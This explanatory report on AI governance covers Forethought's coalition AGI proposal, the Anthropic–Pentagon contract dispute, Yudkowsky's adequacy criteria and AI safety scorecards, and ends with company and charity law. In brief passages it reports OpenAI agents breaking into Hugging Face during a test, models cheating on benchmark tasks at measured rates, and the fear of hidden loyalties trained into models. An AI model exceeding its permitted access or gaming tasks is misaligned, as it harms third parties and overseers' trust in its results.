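The same report advises governments not to merge AI development into a single project unless other dangers require it. Nine months later, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively recommended a merger run by a coalition of democracies. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites.

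The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. They would stop training frontier models outside the project and hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI for them. Votes would follow ownership:

| Owner | Share |
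|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that keep to the project's rules | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies, which get no vote | 23% |

The United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision, and nothing could pass if the United States opposed it. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares were not counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, which is just over two-thirds. It could then meet the voting threshold alone, and only the requirement for six founders to agree would restrain it.

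A government with AGI on its own soil might ignore the votes, so the plan adds physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them.

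Forethought prefers the coalition to private companies mainly because a project with a monopoly would not have to race and could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment. Governments might also protect the weights better. A project run by the United States alone could offer both advantages, but it would give one country control over AGI, which the coalition is meant to avoid.

The main argument against the plan is that it concentrates power. The 2025 report explains this better than the later proposal does. With only one project, no equally capable rival could check its models for hidden loyalties, and a flaw in them would affect every government that relied on them. The project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive than competing companies, and each extra country gives spies another place to look. Bostrom's open global investment model avoids some of these problems by spreading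 ownership abroad while leaving development to regulated companies.

The coalition's legitimacy is limited. Its nine founding countries have about 760 million people, or 9% of humanity. The proposal calls this membership "unrepresentative and unjust" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give other countries some control. A United Nations project would be more legitimate, but less feasible and more open to authoritarian influence. Countries outside the coalition would get a share of the profits if they stopped training frontier models and lose all trade in AI if they refused, so those that agreed would not be consenting very freely.

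The plan is clearly better than a purely American project if its safeguards work. Whether it is better than regulated companies depends on whether racing or concentration of power is more dangerous, and Forethought's author is not confident about the answer.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought over who may set limits on a powerful system. The Department had used Claude since 2024 under terms that always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out most of the facts, which neither side disputes.

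| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The Department asks for "all lawful uses"; Anthropic drops most of its restrictions but keeps these two |
| 24 February 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree |
| 26 February | Dario Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth bars military contractors from any business with it |
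| 3–4 March | The Department labels Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws |
| 27 August | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco strikes down one of the labels and blocks the wider bans |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other label, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened either to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei noted that these threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

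He gave different reasons for the two limits. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but that current AI is too unreliable to run them. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the Department makes military decisions and may choose another supplier, and he offered to help it switch.

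#### A principle kept at a cost

On one reading, Anthropic did what people hope a company with a mission will do. Amodei refused two days after hearing the threats, so he knew that the company could lose far more than a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Payne's *Catholic Moral Theologians Urge Federal Court To Support ‘Clear Boundaries’* reports that a group of Catholic theologians told the appeals court that the company had acted as a "responsible and moral corporate citizen".

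The limits were also not a sudden demand, since Lin found that the Department had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while they were in force. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Department used Claude. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. On 4 March, when the label was already in place, a senior official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

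#### An elected government overruled

On the other reading, a company that nobody elected tried to overrule an elected government. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that the armed forces should not answer to "unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight a war, and that a supplier that can withhold its technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

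The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Department also said it had no interest in either of the forbidden uses. It wanted the law, rather than a supplier, to set the limits. This argument is strong on surveillance, because Amodei conceded that some of what he refused to support may be legal. Anthropic was therefore using a contract to impose a rule that Congress could have passed but hadn't. According to a Department official, Anthropic also said in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company for permission to make an exception, which would hardly be practical in the middle of a battle.

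The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that what matters under the law is the company's actions, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The majority feared that a model with too many restrictions might stop working during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

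The two rulings can stand together because they apply different laws. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, explains that the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case.

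#### When a refusal becomes a veto

Declining to sell is different from giving the buyer orders, provided the buyer can go elsewhere. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that the Department had many other suppliers, so "veto" exaggerates what happened in February. The word would be fair if Anthropic had the only system good enough for the job, or if every leading developer refused together. The second reading therefore becomes stronger as Anthropic gets further ahead of its rivals.

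The government had a clear right to stop buying from Anthropic, and Lin agreed. Barring military contractors from all dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defence, went well beyond that right.

One of the Department's fears was that Anthropic might secretly train a model to follow the company's moral judgments instead of the customer's orders. That would be a hidden loyalty of the kind Forethought describes, and far harder to defend than an open refusal. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had done this or planned to. An independent audit of each model would be a better test than relying on either side's word.

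The 2025 Forethought report recommends contracts that let both the company and the government veto especially dangerous uses of AI, so that neither could approve them alone. It notes that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. The Pentagon dispute supports that, since Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the last two. It also shows how heavily a government can penalise a company for keeping them. Anthropic argues in its petition that the September ruling extends a law aimed at hostile foreigners to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. If the ruling stands, other developers will have good reason to accept whatever terms the military wants.

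Anthropic's limits also have a weakness from the public's point of view, because the company chose them itself. Its founders, who hold a majority in most shareholder votes, could support dropping them next year without consulting anyone outside the company. An act of Congress on surveillance and autonomous weapons would have a better claim to legitimacy than either Anthropic's terms or Hegseth's demand, and would bind the Department whichever developer it bought from.

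## Lists of criteria and scorecards

In 2026 Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons at great cost, but it also dropped its pledge to pause. Anyone who wants a single verdict on the company has to combine facts like these. They can set a minimum for each criterion, so that one serious failure is enough to fail the organisation, or average the criteria, so that strengths make up for weaknesses. Most scorecards use averages, but an early list of criteria used minimums.

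### Six dimensions of an adequate project

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, set out what an organisation building AGI would need before a well-meaning researcher should join it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote the list in November 2017, and MIRI published it with light edits in May 2022. He described up to four main levels for each dimension:

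| Dimension | Token | Improving | Adequate | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command: who controls the project in law and in practice | People who reject the idea of aligning AGI do not hold power | A contract gives control of the technology to researchers who understand alignment, not to the board | The whole board understands the difficulty and danger | No local authority could step in and undo safety measures |
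| Research closure: keeping discoveries from spreading | Staff may leave some findings unpublished, at a moderate cost to themselves | A closed group works inside the project with leaders' approval | Everyone accepts secrecy and learns only what they need | None given |
| Operational security: preventing theft | Strangers cannot wander through the building | Staff encrypt data and sign confidentiality agreements | A major government could not quietly steal the code without unusual effort | Military-grade protection |
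| Common good commitment: whom the project is for | Nobody talks openly of becoming dictator | Leaders favour being nice to people and would release a cancer cure if they had one | Leaders commit to what humanity would want on reflection, and put avoiding its destruction first | None given |
| Alignment mindset: how seriously the project takes the problem | Some leaders realise that AI won't automatically do what they want | Safety research is neither obvious nor wrong | Someone able to invent deep new safety methods leads the technical work | None given |
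| Resources: ability to stay ahead | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | Roughly the strength of Facebook's AI laboratory in 2017 | A two-year lead over anyone else | One project that good researchers join instead of competing with it |

For resources, he added a fifth level, which he called unrealistic. It is a single worldwide project with no rivals and at least ten extra years to get alignment right. He advised against attempting it because he expected the attempt to create a more dangerous competitor.

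A project at one of the lower levels still fails. Yudkowsky expected a period of at least a year in which a developer's AGI could destroy the world if someone removed its safeguards, but could not yet be trusted to stop other people from building a dangerous AGI. If spies copied the project's code during that period, he thought they would very probably cause the catastrophe themselves, even if the project had a two-year lead and superb safety researchers. In 2017 he knew of no project that a researcher who cared about the common good could join. In a 2022 comment on the post, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that no project was anywhere near adequate on all six dimensions.

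Some readers doubted that secrecy would make a project safer. One pointed out that every extra person who knows what a project is doing could warn it of a stupid mistake, and that secretive groups are prone to groupthink. Another noted that researchers can leave and use what they have learned at a rival, however good the security is. A third disputed Yudkowsky's guess that the US National Security Agency had resources at the "improving" level, arguing that the agency's managers can tell whether a hacker has got into a router but not whether an AI researcher is bluffing. A regular writer on the forum asked which improvements were achievable, since Yudkowsky often warned that trying for a higher level could backfire.

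The most important objection for legitimacy came from a reader who thought the plan amounted to taking over the world first and deciding later how to use the power. Bensinger replied that somebody has to stop others from building a lethal AGI, and that the project could then take its time and consult everyone else. He accepted that this carried serious moral hazards. Yudkowsky would even want an adequate board to accept that technical leaders had prepared to erase the disks if the board suddenly decided to publish the AI. That would protect the world from a reckless board but leave the technical leaders answerable to nobody.

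Alignment mindset is the hardest dimension for an outsider to use. Yudkowsky argued that people who lack it cannot recognise it in others, and that in practice a new project would have to rely on him or his colleague Nate Soares. He made a partial exception for the researcher Paul Christiano. The public cannot apply a test that depends on the judgment of two or three people, even if he was right about how rare the skill was.

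### What experts agreed on in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) contains a longer and milder list. The team, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 92 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what developers should do. Fifty-one replied. The scale ran from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

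On average, respondents agreed with every statement, with a mean rating of 1.39. Several practices each had 98% agreement, including assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, letting third parties audit models, restricting how customers use them and hiring people to attack them to find faults. Support was weakest for notifying other developers (a mean rating of 0.4), avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.6) and letting developers scrutinise one another (0.7). These practices could slow a company down or expose it to its rivals.

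Respondents who worked for developers agreed more strongly with the proposed practices than academics did (1.54 versus 1.16). This is less surprising given that Schuett and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and that agreeing did not commit anyone's employer to anything. Respondents also did not have to say which practices mattered most, so the results cannot help anyone weigh one against another. Nearly every expert endorsed outside audits, but three years later the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company had genuinely independent reviews of its safety evaluations.

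### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its staff collected public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent each a list of 35 questions, which five answered. They sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous abilities and who carries them out.
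- Current harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, incidents, privacy and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers the quality of published policies.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers company structure and whistleblowing.
- Information sharing (10) covers disclosure, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

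Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades for the domains they knew about. The institute did not set weights for the indicators, so each reviewer decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
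|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
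| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety is the weakest domain. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" for it, and credited them mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers.

### What lies behind a governance grade

The first of the four governance indicators, company structure and mandate, covers whether a company has enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. The other three cover whistleblowing: how much of its whistleblowing policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated staff who raised concerns. To judge the quality of the policy, the Future of Life Institute scored 29 details from 0 to 10, using international standards and some additions for AI.

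Anthropic got a B for governance and OpenAI a C. The reviewers saw this evidence:

| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and mandate | Public benefit corporation; trustees without a financial stake elect a growing part of the board | Public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, whose committee oversees safety |
| Publication of policy | Published policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework | Published policy on raising concerns |
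| Quality of policy | 5.7 out of 10 | 5.4 out of 10 |
| Treatment of staff | No known retaliation; gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in 2024 | Past disputes over such clauses; dismissed an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature, citing sexual discrimination |

The two companies' policies differ little in quality. Anthropic scored 10 for letting anonymous staff exchange messages with investigators, and OpenAI scored zero. OpenAI scored 10 both for promising to acknowledge reports within seven days and for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, and Anthropic scored zero on both. Google's policy scored 5.6, higher than OpenAI's, but Google DeepMind got a lower governance grade. Structure and treatment of staff probably explain most of the gap, but the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so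 outsiders cannot confirm this.

The evidence on Anthropic's structure was also old. The Future of Life Institute marked it as unchanged from mid-2025, and the text repeats the institute's earlier evidence sheet almost word for word. It leaves out the founders' special share, which Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus months after the reviewers had finished.

If a reviewer weighted the four governance indicators equally, company structure would make up a quarter of one of the six domains, or about 4% of the overall score. Who controls the company would then count a third as much as whistleblowing.

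### Averages, weights and the weakest grade

The index uses the American grade-point system, in which a B counts as 3.0 and a plus or minus changes the number by about 0.3. Readers can use these values to check the overall scores.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Existential safety | 1.3 | 1.3 |
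| Governance and accountability | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Information sharing | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Average of these numbers | 2.55 | 2.10 |
| Published score | 2.66 | 2.28 |

Both averages are lower than the published scores, most likely because the Future of Life Institute averages the exact numbers but rounds down to get the letters, so a domain score of 2.29 appears as a C. Rounding down also explains OpenAI's overall C, because its 2.28 is just under the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute's table marks this C as a fall from the previous edition, although the text of the same report gives the grade as a C+.

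Someone who cares most about who controls a company might let governance count for half and the other five domains share the rest. For Anthropic those five average 2.46, so its new score is half of 3.0 plus half of 2.46, or 2.73. OpenAI's five average 2.12, which gives it 2.06. The gap between the companies grows from 0.45 to 0.67, but their order stays the same. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, so the order of the three barely depends on the weights.

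The weights given to each criterion matter more lower in the ranking. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have the same grades except in governance, where Alibaba has a D- and Z.ai an F. They are almost level in the published ranking, but if governance counts for half of the overall score, Alibaba scores 0.69 and Z.ai 0.34.

The result changes most if each company's lowest grade becomes its overall grade, as Yudkowsky's reasoning would suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI then tie on D+, Google DeepMind gets a D, and the other six fail. This is a harsh way to judge an ordinary company, but it makes more sense when the danger is losing control of an AI. Good marks in other areas, such as publishing documents, would not reduce that danger.

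An average can also hide a serious concern. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, pointed out that the index's top company, Anthropic, faced questions about whether its technology had helped to target a girls' school in Minab, Iran, where a strike killed around 120 girls. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the system had been used, but that such a use would not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. Reviewers criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", yet its B- for current harms was still the best of the nine companies. Military use is one of nine indicators in that category, so with equal weights it would account for about 2% of the overall score.

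### Other ratings and what they measure

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) of SaferAI assessed 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. In a 2025 round of ratings, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. It updated the ratings in July 2026.

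Fixed weights make SaferAI's method easier to repeat than the institute's, but the frameworks it rates only set out what companies promise to do. Raters can also disagree widely about what companies have published. In an earlier exercise, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge scored companies' responses to a government request for their safety policies. It gave Google DeepMind 75%, even though the company had not yet published its policy on scaling its models responsibly. The Cambridge score mainly reflected how fully a company had answered the request, while SaferAI compared companies with a much more demanding standard.

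The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores companies on what they disclose about their main models, such as training data, computing power and effects after release. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025, according to the Brazilian report *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (Exame, 2026). IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had added indicators and companies, including xAI, so part of the fall may come from the change in method. A company with a dangerous model could still score well by fully describing its poor safeguards.

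Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch examines what companies do to avert catastrophic risks, including the safety research they publish. He last updated it in September 2025, before most of the events that now matter for judging these companies. The OpenAI Report Card covers only one company.

None of these ratings shows how a particular model behaves. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned readers not to treat the institute's grades as certificates of a model's safety in use. In early December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a tracker that tests models on 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, in one test OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on 0.8% of the tasks, two of Anthropic's models on 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 on 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 62.8%. But two other Google models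 did best at resisting hidden malicious instructions, so a single grade for Google would hide large differences between its products.

| Rating | What it measures | What a good score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Experts' opinion of a company's safety practices | One grave failure among many indicators |
| SaferAI | Quality of the written safety framework | Whether the company follows it |
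| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure about models | Whether what it discloses is safe |
| AI Lab Watch | Efforts to prevent catastrophe, up to September 2025 | Anything since |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Behaviour of particular models in tests | How the company makes decisions |

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, also chairs the OpenAI committee that can halt a release. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings, but the connection is still relevant to readers when Gray Swan's tracker ranks an OpenAI model first.

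The ratings share material, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, and used AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. If SaferAI had misread a policy, reviewers for the index could have repeated the mistake.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The Future of Life Institute relies mostly on what companies disclose and has to assume that their official statements are true, which can lead to errors. In July 2025, for example, it told its reviewers that xAI was a Nevada benefit corporation. The company had quietly given up that status in May 2024 but went on claiming it in court. The institute later corrected its account. It also admits that it cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights, since they rarely reveal this.

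Published policies can even count for more than conduct. Alibaba dismissed an employee in 2021 after she publicly accused a manager and a client of sexual assault, along with ten colleagues who had spread the news inside the company. Z.ai has no known case of retaliation, yet Alibaba got the higher governance grade. Alibaba's code of ethics includes some protection for whistleblowers, while Z.ai has published no policy and skipped that part of the institute's questions. The result is odd, although reviewers may have had other reasons, and an absence of reported cases proves little about how Z.ai treats its staff.

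Reviewers' discretion lets an expert notice that a policy has little substance when a checklist would give it full marks, but it also makes small differences in score meaningless. If all seven reviewers had graded OpenAI in a domain and one had graded it a whole letter higher, that domain's score would have risen by a seventh of a point and the overall score by about 0.024, enough to take OpenAI from 2.28 to roughly the boundary for a C+. The Future of Life Institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators since its December 2025 edition, so the fall in OpenAI's grade may not reflect any change at OpenAI.

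Companies can also raise their scores by improving what reviewers look at and little else. The Future of Life Institute's website lists ways for each company to raise its future grade "with relatively modest effort". Some of these would take a great deal of effort, such as Anthropic restoring its pledge to pause, but Anthropic could raise one of its whistleblowing marks from 0 to 10 with a sentence promising to acknowledge reports within a week, whether or not anyone acted on them. Court records and interviews with former staff would be harder for companies to influence, but also much more expensive to collect.

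The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its views affect what it measures. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's questions. With equal weights, the two would make up about 3% of the overall score, too little to explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral. The choice of reviewers could matter more. David Krueger, one of the seven, called the industry's lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". A panel of people who thought catastrophe unlikely would probably have given higher grades for existential safety, or left the domain out. The factual evidence is easier to accept than the grades because the institute publishes it with links.

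### Chinese companies under state rules

Chinese law requires AI companies to file their algorithms with regulators, assess security before release and label AI-generated content. Fines can reach 5% of turnover. But no binding national rule explicitly covers frontier risks, and China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers. American companies have made more voluntary promises, which is the kind of evidence that most scorecards collect. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law so that they would not assume Chinese companies were indifferent when they were working under a different system.

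The reviewers had to decide whether a company deserves credit for obeying the state. They wrote that Z.ai's rating largely reflected Chinese regulation, and called deferring entirely to the government "complete passivity" as a strategy for very advanced AI. That criticism is fair if the aim is to judge a company's own initiative, but a safeguard protects the public just as well when the law requires it. The same difficulty now arises in the United States. California requires frontier developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and as such laws improve, compliance becomes weaker evidence of a company's character.

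Nationality does not explain the low grades by itself. Mistral came last, and xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies.

### Whether scores predict conduct or change it

No known published study has tested whether any of these scores predicts how a company will behave. Events since July 2026 offer a rough check on the index. OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment in the same month that its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Its grade was only a C+, but nothing in the ranking suggested that OpenAI was more likely than Google DeepMind to have such an accident.

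The reviewers' written comments were more useful. They criticised OpenAI for letting outsiders test a model only after staff had used it widely, and urged it to assess the risks of internal use first. The agents that reached Hugging Face came from models OpenAI was testing internally. Reviewers also found that OpenAI's treatment of critics did not match its whistleblowing policy. Months later, it dismissed three safety researchers, who dispute its reasons. Anthropic's delay in November is consistent with its top ranking. But these are a few cases chosen after the fact. A fair test would decide in advance which outcomes to count, such as serious accidents or broken promises, and count them for all nine companies over several years.

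Both main scorecards are meant to change companies' conduct. The Future of Life Institute wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", and SaferAI wants to improve risk management and make companies more accountable, according to a statement quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*. Some companies have improved on what the raters measure. Meta rose from a D to a D+ after publishing a more detailed framework. But it published the framework as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States and after a change in its leadership, so its earlier grade may have played no part in the decision.

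Other evidence suggests that public grading has little influence. The four highest-ranked companies retreated from their pledges to pause despite being publicly graded. In 2026, xAI declined to answer the institute's questions for the first time since the first edition, which suggests that a company with poor grades may stop cooperating. The best evidence of influence would be a company that made a change against its commercial interests and cited a low grade as the reason, but none of the nine is known to have done so.

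## Enforcement through company and charity law

Unlike a low grade on a scorecard, a court order legally binds a company. Courts act only on cases brought by someone with standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Few people have standing to claim that an AI developer has neglected its mission. Shareholders with a large enough holding can bring such a claim against a PBC, while for a charity this power belongs mainly to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. OpenAI is subject to both sets of rules because a charity controls its PBC. Anthropic has never been a charity, so attorneys general have no comparable authority over its mission.

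### Suits by shareholders

Under the Delaware Code, shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance profit, outsiders' interests and the public benefit only if they own enough shares, "individually or collectively", on the day the suit begins. At an unlisted company, they need at least 2% of the outstanding shares. At a company listed on a national stock exchange, they need at least 2% or shares with a market value of at least $2 million, whichever is less.

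Anthropic had an expected value of $1.4 trillion shortly before its listing. If every share is worth the same, the rule works out as follows for a company of that size:

| Status | Calculation | Minimum holding |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted | 2% of $1.4 trillion | $28 billion |
| Listed | The lesser of $28 billion and $2 million | $2 million |

Listing cut the minimum stake needed to sue Anthropic's directors by a factor of 14,000. At the closing price on its first day of trading, $2 million bought about 20,600 shares, so 200 people with $10,000 each could sue together. OpenAI is still unlisted. Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gave OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion in May, so its shareholders would need about $17 billion of stock to sue. The OpenAI Foundation has far more than that, but it can remove the directors instead of suing them.

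Listing therefore makes it much easier for shareholders to sue. A charity worried about AI could buy $2 million of Anthropic shares just for the right to sue. In a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, the plaintiff must normally have owned stock when the directors made the disputed decision, so the charity would have to buy early. Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), an older version of the rule, gave large holders a right to bring derivative suits. The current wording bars anyone below the minimum from bringing any type of suit to enforce the balance.

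The low threshold also helps shareholders who think a company is too careful. Their financial interests are one of the three things directors must balance, so a hedge fund with $2 million of shares could claim that the board had given up too much profit for safety.

These thresholds never applied to xAI because it was a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has its own statute. Once xAI gave up that status, its shareholders no longer had a public benefit to enforce.

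### What a shareholder could win

Winning a case is harder than bringing one, because the statute protects almost any decision that is informed and disinterested. Suppose testers warn that a new model could help someone build a weapon. If the directors release it without asking for the test results, a shareholder can argue that they were uninformed. If they read the results and release it anyway, they are probably protected, so the statute encourages boards to hear warnings much more than to act on them.

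A shareholder could also argue that a director was not disinterested, perhaps because he owned part of a supplier that gained from the decision.

Even a successful plaintiff would rarely win damages. Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under the PBC statute, a failure to balance counts as neither if the director had no conflict of interest, unless the company's certificate provides otherwise. A shareholder could usually hope for no more than a court order, perhaps one telling the board to reconsider. In a derivative suit, any money would go to the company.

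Suppose such an order delayed a product and cost a $1.4 trillion company $10 billion of its value. A shareholder who had sued for the order and held $2 million of stock would lose about $14,000, plus any legal costs the company did not cover. Nearly all the benefit of a safer model would go to other people. A shareholder might still sue out of conviction, but would have no financial reason to.

A developer could make the duty stricter by stating in its certificate that a failure to balance is a breach of loyalty. Directors would then risk their own money, but they would keep their wide discretion, and some good candidates might refuse to join the board.

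### Why charities answer to attorneys general

A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous to defend its purpose themselves, so the law gives that job to the attorney general. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

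California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere. A petition published by the San Francisco Foundation argued that this authority clearly covered OpenAI, because it built up its assets in California, does most of its work there and has little contact with Delaware.

Donors and members of the public usually have no standing to sue a charity. A donor has given the money away and keeps no claim on it unless the terms of the gift reserve one. A member of the public has no more at stake than anyone else, and if everyone could sue, a charity might spend its donations defending itself against people who preferred other projects. A charity's own directors can often sue, but they are usually the people whose decisions are in dispute, so there may be nobody else who can act if the attorney general does nothing.

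Company and charity law has changed a frontier developer's plans most in OpenAI's case, where both attorneys general acted. In December 2024 the company proposed a PBC in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer have control. More than 50 organisations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate (Los Angeles Times, *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition*, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank. After pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control.

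### The October 2025 agreements

OpenAI signed an agreement with Bonta on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced very similar conditions the next day. The table combines the main terms of the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with Delaware's conditions.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit and cannot change it without the nonprofit's written approval | The nonprofit's board could approve a change |
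| Charter | The PBC publishes OpenAI's 2018 Charter and uses its principles to pursue the mission | The principles are vague |
| Safety decisions | The PBC's directors consider only the mission, not stockholders' money | The agreement does not define "safety and security issues" |
| Safety and Security Committee | A contract gives the committee a right of approval over the PBC's safety-related actions; it can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allow it | The contract is not public |
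| Control | The nonprofit appoints and removes the PBC's directors | This lasts only while the nonprofit keeps its special shares, and its board may give them up |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors stay off the PBC's board | All the others can sit on both |
| Resources | The PBC gives the nonprofit the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge | The nonprofit has to ask |
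| Reporting | The PBC publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | No standard for its contents |
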